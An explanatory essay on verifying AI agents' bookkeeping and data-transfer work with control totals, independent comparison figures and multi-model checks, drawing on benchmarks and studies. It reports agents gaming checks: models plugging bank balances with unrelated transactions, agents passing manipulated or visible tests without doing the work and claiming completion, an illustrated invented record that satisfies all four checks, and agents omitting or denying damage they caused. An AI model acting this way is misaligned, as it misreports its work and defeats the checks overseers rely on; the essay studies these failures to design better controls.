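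The program raised no false alarms, partly because Panda had chosen rules that hold exactly in the unaltered accounts and had calculated some missing figures from the others so that they would fit. When Panda added 15 more rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. One new rule equated spending on equipment with all the cash used for investing. Companies also buy and sell other businesses, so the two figures could differ by more than 1,000% in correct accounts.

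An accountant would know when such a rule applies, but most of the 14 language models that Panda tested seemed not to. Panda gave the models 105 sets of accounts, 62 of them altered, and a checklist of relationships to examine. Nine models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the correct accounts, and seven of those, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all of them. Fifty-nine percent of the accounts those seven flagged had been altered, the same share as in the whole test.

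The arithmetic behind these alarms was often correct. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because the company's total for current assets was $35.0 billion. The shortened accounts did not list the remaining current assets. Panda's checklist contained simplified sums of this kind and may have encouraged the mistake, so the models might do better with other instructions.

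Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than several of the models that flagged everything, sorted all 105 correctly. But some of the altered figures could be recognized by their decimals, because the accounts otherwise used whole millions. For example, a 0.5% change turned $532 million into $534.66 million. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude Sonnet 4 found 49 of the 62, again with no false alarms. The 15 rules did clearly worse, catching 32 of the same 62 before rounding.

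Finding an error is only part of an auditor's job. *AuditBench* (2025), another test with altered accounts, found that models struggled to explain the errors they detected and to cite the relevant accounting standards.

### When the model sees the difference

Tumpati and colleagues gave models a chance to look for their mistakes, as a bookkeeper does when totals disagree. After a model's first attempt, a program replayed the journal entries and compared the result with the model's balance sheet. If they differed, the program returned the differences, for example that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries gave $51,300. The model could then revise its work once, without being shown the correct answer.

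For the three models with a large gap that were tested this way, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. In 45 of Gemini 3 Flash's cases, the entries led to the right balance sheet but the model reported a wrong one. A single revision fixed 84% of these. Having the model make three separate attempts and a program choose the most consistent one fixed only 29%.

The same feedback made the models worse at reporting contradictory documents. In the main test, without feedback, the six models noticed that something was wrong in 80% of attempts and identified the right kind of contradiction in 72%. They did best on bank statements whose closing balance did not match the transactions (98%) and worst on claims for tax refunds that the documents did not support (23%). They identified only 60% of the invoices whose lines and tax did not add up to the total, an error that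 a simple program could have found by addition.

With feedback, correct reports fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 23 bundles in this experiment contained contradictions, so these drops represent 3, 4 and 12 bundles. The drop for Gemini could be due to chance, but after a second round of feedback it grew to 22 points, or 5 bundles, which was statistically significant.

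Tumpati and colleagues suggest that when a model overlooks a contradiction at first, the list of differences leads it to reconcile the figures instead of questioning the documents. This can't fully explain the drop in score, because a contradiction the model overlooked would have counted as a miss without feedback too. The models must also have withdrawn some correct reports or made fewer of them in the first place.

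If one bundle in ten contained a contradiction (a rate assumed for illustration) and the results for Claude Haiku carried over, feedback would produce at least 270 more correct balance sheets and about 52 fewer correct reports of contradictions per 1,000 bundles. Most of the wrong balance sheets had disagreed with the model's own entries, so a program could already detect them. An unreported contradiction is more serious because it is a silent error in accounts that look tidy.

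The model also had little need to revise anything in these cases, because the program had already calculated the balance sheet that followed from the entries. The program could have used that balance sheet and kept the model's first judgement about the documents. In the main test, the balance sheets replayed from Gemini 3 Flash's entries were correct 31 percentage points more often than the ones it reported. Feedback produced about the same gain.

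### Making the bank balance agree

Models have also altered their books to pass a check. In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, in which models kept a real software company's accounts month by month for a year. Penrose compared the results with a certified accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

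If each month had added another error of 1%, the difference after a year would have been about 12%. Earlier errors evidently led to further ones. Models recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, had trouble correcting them afterwards, and eventually stopped trying. Penrose also reported that models had used unrelated transactions to make bank balances agree.

Such an entry is a plug, but it is harder to spot than an unexplained sum in profit and loss because a real transaction seems to justify it. Suppose the delivery business paid €540 for its van and €90 for rent, and a model recorded the van at €450. The cash account is then €90 higher than the bank balance. If the model finds the rent payment and enters it again, the two balances agree. The van is now €90 too low and the rent €90 too high, and comparing the balances no longer reveals either mistake.

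A bank statement is no longer an independent check if the bookkeeper may choose entries to fit its balance. Comparing individual payments makes such fitting harder. The bank statement has payments of €540 and €90, while the ledger has €450, €90 and €90. Both lists add up to €630, but a program that matches them line by line would find no ledger entry for the €540 payment.

The models Penrose tested are well over a year old, and AccountingBench covered only one company. But models have also gamed tests in other kinds of work, so this behavior does not seem limited to accounting.

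### Accounting tasks in late 2026

The best recent evidence on what models can do comes from APEX-Accounting, a test by Mercor, which sells training data for AI, and Ramp, which sells software to accountants. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues described it in *APEX-Accounting* (July 2026). The original version has 160 tasks set at ten imaginary companies, each at the end of a month. A model gets a short request and has to find the relevant files itself. Accountants wrote an average of 14 criteria for each task, and another language model marks the answers against them.

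The table shows the results of the four best models, out of nine. Each attempted every task eight times.

| Model | Criteria met, on average | Tasks fully correct on a single attempt | Tasks fully correct at least once in eight | Tasks fully correct all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
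| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

The scores are weak evidence of how models handle routine work, because Benchek and colleagues kept only the hardest companies and tasks from a pool of 599 on which models had mostly scored well. People could still do the tasks. Independent accountants solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria.

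The repeated attempts also show that a model gains little from doing the same task again. If Claude Fable 5 had a 9.5% chance of success on every task and every attempt were independent, it would solve 1 − 0.905⁸ = 55% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it solved only 20%. Most of its failures evidently came from the task rather than chance, so a second attempt would often fail too.

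Checking with a different model does not always catch an error either, because both models can make the same one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 posted the same wrong cost difference because both used the same unsuitable source. Repeated keying has the same problem when two typists misread a badly written digit the same way.

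Scores have risen since July. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, which are too close to rank. The test had shrunk to 100 tasks by then, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that models cannot reliably close a company's books, because the best ones meet most of the criteria but complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

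Models do better on simpler questions. The accounting-software company DualEntry has its own benchmark of 101 questions, including 13 on writing balanced journal entries. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that the best model failed about one task in six. Models can also help when an accountant remains in charge. Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT in which accountants with AI tools finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, without loss of quality.

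To find out why models fail, Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 poor results from the three best models in July. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) attributes 53 of these to failures of reasoning and none to misuse of the software. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a manager's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that a charity was not yet free to spend. The entry had the right form and a definite amount, but nobody had authorised it.

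Software that checks the form of a model's actions does little about such mistakes. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models in a system that Ramp had helped design. Among other things, the system blocked repeated commands and checked that each command was valid. The average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

One task from Mercor's public examples involves something close to the old error of principle. When a law firm pays certain costs on behalf of its clients, it should record them as an asset until the clients repay it. The task was to compare the firm's list of these costs with the matching account in its ledger, and to check whether the firm had classified its costs correctly.

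Muse Spark 1.1 found that the list and the account both stood at $0.00. It also found that the firm's figures matched its client trust account, its time-recording system and the papers from a legal settlement. It identified three mislabeled transactions, worth $2,950, and reported that the ledger needed no correction.

But the firm had recorded $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in the asset account. Muse Spark 1.1 had retrieved the bills but not opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees. It then took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing. The list and the account agreed because the firm had left the fees out of both.

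## Which errors of AI agents an invariant can expose

AI agents also do clerical work outside accounting, such as moving records from one database to another. Much of this work should leave certain totals unchanged, so the old controls apply to it almost directly. These controls miss much the same errors as they did in ledgers.

### Moving 1,000 customer records

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, numbered 1001 to 2000, who owe it €250,000 in total. Its old database has 940 private customers in one table and 60 business customers in another. An agent has to copy all 1,000 records into a new database. Each record contains a customer number, a name, an address, a branch number and the balance owed, including sales tax.

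After the agent finishes, a program runs four checks on the new database. It counts the records, adds up the balances, and adds up the customer numbers to get a hash total, which should be 1,500,500. It also looks for invalid references, meaning branch numbers that don't belong to any of the company's six branches. The table shows the results for six possible mistakes, each occurring on its own.

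| Mistake | Records | Balances (€) | Hash total | Invalid references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1,500,500 | 0 |
| Customer 1417, who owes €320, lost | 999 | 249,680 | 1,499,083 | 0 |
| Customer 1203 lost and 1582 copied twice (both owe nothing) | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1,500,879 | 0 |
| Branch 4 copied as 9 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1,500,500 | 1 |
| Balances of customers 1417 (€320) and 1418 (€75) swapped | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1,500,500 | 0 |
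| Balances copied without the 25% sales tax | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,500,500 | 0 |
| Business table never read | 940 | 180,000 | 1,382,270 | 0 |

As with the lost punched card, the differences in the totals identify the missing record: customer 1417, who owes €320.

If the agent loses one customer's record and copies another's twice, the record count is still right. The total of the balances is right too, because neither customer owes anything, so only the hash total (the sum of the customer numbers) reveals the mistake. The hash total is 379 too high, which doesn't identify the two customers because 621 pairs of customer numbers differ by 379. But the program can easily list the customer numbers that appear twice.

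The invalid branch number shows up only in the last column. If the agent had written branch 5 instead of branch 4, nothing would have shown up, because branch 5 exists.

If two balances are swapped, all four checks still pass. Multiplying each customer number by its balance and adding the products would catch the swap, as with the three payments on punched cards. A computer can do this quickly, but it can just as easily compare every new record with the old one. Totals save little work when both databases are at hand and are most useful when the original records are somewhere else.

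In the last two rows, €200,000 differs from €250,000 and 940 differs from 1,000. Whether the program catches these errors depends on where it got the correct figures.

### Where the comparison figure comes from

Suppose the agent confuses two columns in the old database and copies balances without tax. If it also writes the query that adds up the old balances, it will probably choose the same column again, and the old and new totals will then both be €200,000. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know about the business table will count 940 records in each database.

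In symbols, let S be the contents of the old database, R what the agent reads from it, C the copy, and T any total. If the agent computes the comparison figure from its own reading, the check is

h = T(C) − T(R).

When the agent copies everything it read correctly, C equals R and h is zero, however much R differs from S. The check tests the writing but not the reading. To test both, the program needs a figure F that does not depend on R, so that

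h = T(C) − F.

Such checks must therefore use a comparison figure from a source the agent did not write. In the example, the company's ledger shows that customers owe €250,000. The copy's total differs from this by €50,000 if the tax is missing and by €70,000 if the business customers are missing. The table compares four possible sources for the figure, assuming that the agent has not noticed its own mistake.

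| Source of the comparison figure | Customer 1417 lost | Balances without tax | Business table never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report that it copied everything | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Totals of the records the agent read | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Separate program that counts the customers in every table | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Total owed by customers, from the ledger | Caught | Caught | Caught |

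The ledger's total stays the same when the record of a customer who owes nothing disappears, so it makes sense to check the separate count of customers as well.

An agent's own report is the weakest evidence of its errors, even when the damage is large. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small, freely downloadable models database tasks that contained hazards. In at least 20% of the trials in which a model caused damage, it left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing one. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, the models missed or denied the change. Larger models may report more reliably, but a model can't report an error it hasn't detected.

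The agent must also be unable to delete the outside evidence. In 215 of the 392 trials in which agents permanently lost protected data under the databases' standard settings, the only thing missing was a backup copy of the orders. One task had told the agents to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list didn't mention the backup. In the customer example, the company should keep the old database, and revoke the agent's permission to change it, until somebody has finished comparing it with the new one.

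### Two ways to check a real transfer

*Agents Propose, Code Verifies, Humans Decide* (Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for loading scientific data that follows this rule closely. Language models suggest how to organise the data, but they never see the full data or write any values. Ordinary programs measure the source files, test each suggestion against the measurements, load the data and compare the result with the source.

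One of the datasets comes from a study of respiratory viruses with 151 subjects. Its clinical data is in seven files, each with subjects numbered from 1. If a model identifies subjects by number alone and the loading program keeps one record per number, only 30 subjects remain, and most of the samples are assigned to the wrong person. Some sensible checks would still pass, because the old files and the new table both contain 30 different subject numbers and every sample refers to a subject that exists. Counting the subjects in each file separately and adding the counts gives 151, which exposes the mistake. In one run, a model suggested identifying subjects this way, and the program rejected it.

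Across four datasets, the system loaded or set aside all 45.1 million values, with no difference between the source and the result. Rankothge and colleagues also planted one error in each of nine copies of the data, such as a duplicated row or the word "high" in a column of numbers. The system set aside or recorded all nine errors, but none of them replaced one plausible number with another. If a laboratory had typed 2.5 as 5.2, the system would have copied 5.2 and found no difference.

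*AptMQL-Bench* (2026) reports that agents redesigning a database sometimes forget columns of a wide table or decide that a whole table is obsolete. One of its checks uses a list that the agent derives from its own design, so a column missing from the design could also be missing from the list. Another check starts from the old database. For every old column, a program looks for the most likely place in the new database and flags any value it can't find there. Auditors do the same kind of check when they trace a document to its entry in the books.

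Some engineers build this separation into the software. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes a system for moving databases in which the part that tests the result can't rely on the part that produced it. It also lists a remaining weakness in that the tests may not cover everything the old database did.

### Finding what the totals missed

Each error that passes the four checks corresponds to a bookkeeping error that leaves the ledger in balance, and people can find both with similar evidence.

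| Error that passes | Counterpart in a ledger | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two balances swapped | Compensating errors | Either customer's old record or latest statement |
| Balances without tax, with totals from the same column | Principle | Any taxed invoice with its customer's balance; the ledger |
| Business table never read, with totals from the same reading | Omission | The old database's list of tables; invoices to business customers; the ledger |
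| Customer assigned to the wrong existing branch | Commission | The old record; the customer's contract |
| Balance already wrong in the old database | Original entry | The invoice, or the customer |

The number of records that need checking depends on the error. If the agent left out the tax, every balance above zero is wrong, and comparing any one of them with the customer's invoices reveals the error. If it swapped two balances, a reviewer who picks 50 of the 1,000 new records at random has about a 10% chance of seeing either of them. A program should compare the balances with the invoices, because it can check all the records.

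To find any of the 60 missing business customers, the reviewer has to start from an outside source, such as the company's invoices. If the reviewer picks 50 of the 1,000 customers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing customer is about 96%.

### Work without a total

An invariant needs something that the work should leave unchanged or change in a known way. Moving data doesn't always preserve the number of records. For example, the agents in *AptMQL-Bench* may combine several tables into one or copy a single row to several places. When the number does change, a program can sometimes calculate what it should be. In the virus study, a table of measurements had 12,023 rows and 2,886 columns, and each value was to get its own row in the new database. The new database had the expected 12,023 × 2,886 = 34,698,378 rows.

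A summary has no such total. Suppose a model summarises a 40-page lease and writes that the tenant may end it with three months' notice, when only the landlord may. A program can check that every name and number in the summary also appears in the lease, much as Hemmer and colleagues checked values against receipts, but this summary would pass despite the error.

The summary may also leave out the most important clause. Someone could catch such omissions by listing the important clauses in advance and looking for each one in the summary. But deciding which clauses are important is much of the work of summarising a lease, so this check takes far more effort than adding up a column.

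Advice is even harder to check. A program can check whether the repayments on a recommended loan add up, but not whether the customer should borrow. The answer may depend on facts that nobody wrote down, and the result may not be known for years. People usually ask for a second opinion in such cases. A second opinion from a language model costs little, so people may be tempted to ask several models and accept the answer that most of them give.

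### Programs that fail together

Comparing two results helps most when their sources make different mistakes. Two typists' slips were largely independent, and software engineers once hoped that the failures of separately written programs would be too. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer uses the result that most versions agree on. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail in the same run only about three times in a million.

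The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on another million tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been run on several million.

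Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, given their failure rates. In fact, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes the faults unique to one program and leaves the common ones.

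Knight and Leveson used student programmers and a single, fairly small problem, and warned that their result might not apply elsewhere. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus closely replicated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the same specification to agents using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all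 three, which can be much larger.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program. When two programs in a group shared the mistake about circles, they outvoted the third.

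### Models that share mistakes

Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers to ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions and how 349 models answered another 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

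| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, to people as well as models, so random choice is a low baseline. But models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors were also correlated in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions.

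*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

The effect on checking is easy to calculate. Suppose two models each miss a share q of the errors they review, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

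q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two models each miss 10% of the errors and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between the mistakes of leading models from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better. With that correlation, both would miss 4.8% of the errors. The correlation between a leading model and a freely downloadable one was only 0.07, and with that correlation both would miss 1.6%. A weaker model can therefore be the better second reader if it doesn't miss many more errors itself.

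Majority voting also corrects fewer errors when programs tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

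A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a vote can't show which one. Sometimes every model is wrong, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions.

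For the customer records, therefore, new evidence may help more than a new model. A second model given the same misleading column name may also copy the balances that exclude tax, whereas the first model might detect its own mistake if given an invoice.

### Passing a test without doing the work

The mistakes so far have been accidents, but an agent may also learn to satisfy a check. Suppose it has lost the record for customer 1417 and has been told to keep working until all four checks pass. The agent can tell from the differences that it needs one more record, with the number 1417 and a balance of €320. If it adds a record with those figures, a valid branch and an invented name, every check will pass. This is a plug, like the unrelated transactions that models used in AccountingBench to make bank balances agree.

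Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured similar behavior in programming in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests to contradict the written instructions and told the models that the instructions took priority, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks from large software projects, but 2.9% of a set of short programming problems.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the models almost never passed in this way. They also did worse on the original tasks, since they could no longer use the tests to find honest mistakes. Letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task cut its pass rate on another set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9%. The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

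These models are more than a year old, but newer ones still take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on making predictions from tables of data. Each task had a shortcut that could raise the visible score but was useless on data the agents never saw. The agents took it in 57.1% of runs. An explicit warning lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In most of these runs, the agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method themselves. Prasad and colleagues designed the tasks to invite shortcuts, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower.

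Both experiments suggest that the agent shouldn't be able to see the comparison figure for the final check, in addition to being unable to change it. Showing an agent its differences before then can help, although Tumpati and colleagues found that such feedback made some models worse at reporting contradictory documents. A company could let the agent see the four totals while it works, then have a separate program compare names and addresses at the end.

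### How much to trust a pass

One view is that these checks cheaply remove a real class of errors, so people can spend their time on the rest. Results from Rankothge and colleagues support this. In 20 runs, nine of the models' first suggestions failed at least one check, and each would have led to a wrong design or to failed or incomplete loading. The system repaired eight of them automatically, and a person fixed the ninth with a one-line request. A person still had to approve every design, but had a problem to resolve in only two of the 20 runs. The models cost less than 50 cents per dataset.

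A check of form alone can catch most errors. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of deciding whether an agent's request to another program is valid. Half of the 600 requests are invalid, which is an artificial proportion. Checking only whether a request has the required form classifies 91.7% of them correctly. If all the valid requests have the required form, this check catches about 250 of the 300 invalid ones. A reviewer would then have to look for about 50 invalid requests among 350, instead of 300 among 600.

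The opposite view is that a passed check makes people trust work that nobody has really examined. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes two coding agents that had to build a library of components that other programs can reuse. An automatic test with 222 parts tried out the components on a demonstration page.

In the six runs without access to the test, the agents produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 parts of the test. In eleven other runs, the agents used the test as they worked, and every result passed 221 or 222 parts. But in seven of those eleven, at least one important function worked only on the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. Some agents still reported that the library was complete. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have preferred these results to the unfinished libraries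 from the first six runs.

That experiment was small, but *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar problem in 30 larger programming tasks. High scores on visible tests often overstated how well a program met its full specification, and the gap grew with the length of the task. Using a model as the judge can also create false confidence. Kim and colleagues found that when a model judged less accurate models, it scored them too high because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

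None of these experiments measured whether human reviewers became less careful after a check passed. If they do, the harm depends on which errors the checks miss. Suppose agents make 100 transfers of customer records, 20 of which contain an error, and a reviewer finds half of the errors of each kind. The table uses invented numbers to show how many faulty transfers remain.

| What the company does | Checks catch 12 of 20 errors | Checks catch 6 of 20 errors |
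|---|---|---|
| Review only | 10 | 10 |
| Checks only | 8 | 14 |
| Checks and review | 4 | 7 |

Adding the checks always helps if the reviewer stays as careful as before. Replacing the reviewer with the checks helps only if they catch a larger share of the errors than the reviewer does, which may stop being true as agents make fewer copying errors.

The program would be more useful if it reported more than "passed". For the customer records, it could state that the new database has 1,000 customers, that their total balance agrees with the ledger, and that nobody has yet compared the names, addresses or individual balances with the old records.
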